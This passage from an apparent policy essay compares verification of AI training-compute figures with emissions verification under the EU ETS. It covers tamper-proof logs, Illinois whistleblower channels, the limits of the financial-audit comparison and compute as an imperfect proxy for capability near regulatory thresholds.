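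Compute may also be easier to verify than emissions. Software can count the operations that chips perform, whereas a cement works has stockpiles, several fuels and meters that drift. If developers could not alter the logs, an audit might resemble continuous emissions monitoring more than a review of invoices. But neither the Commission's guidelines nor the Illinois law sets a standard for such logs, and even tamper-proof logs would not show whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts towards the total.

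People inside AI companies could reveal what auditors miss. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois requires large developers to keep an anonymous internal channel for employees' reports, update the person who reported every month, and send summaries to officers and directors every quarter. An engineer who worked on a training run would probably know if the official compute figure was far too low. Employees are less likely to notice an error of 10% or 20%, which could come from an assumption that only a few people had examined.

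Other comparisons, such as financial auditing, might predict more. Clients also choose and pay financial auditors, who work with a small number of very large companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* draws lessons from several fields of assessment and does not depend on any one of them. The EU ETS is useful here because its verifiers check a physical quantity against a legal threshold for error, which is close to what a compute auditor would do. It is a poorer guide to audits of a developer's safety practices, where there is often no correct number to find.

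An accurate compute figure would also matter less than an accurate emissions figure. A tonne of CO2 does the same damage whichever plant emits it, so the carbon market depends on an accurate count of tonnes. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do, and a developer with better methods may build a more dangerous model with less compute. An error of 20% in the compute figure may therefore do little harm except near the threshold, where it can exempt a developer from notifying the Commission. A regulator with a limited budget would do better to closely examine the few runs near the threshold than to demand the same precision from all 20.
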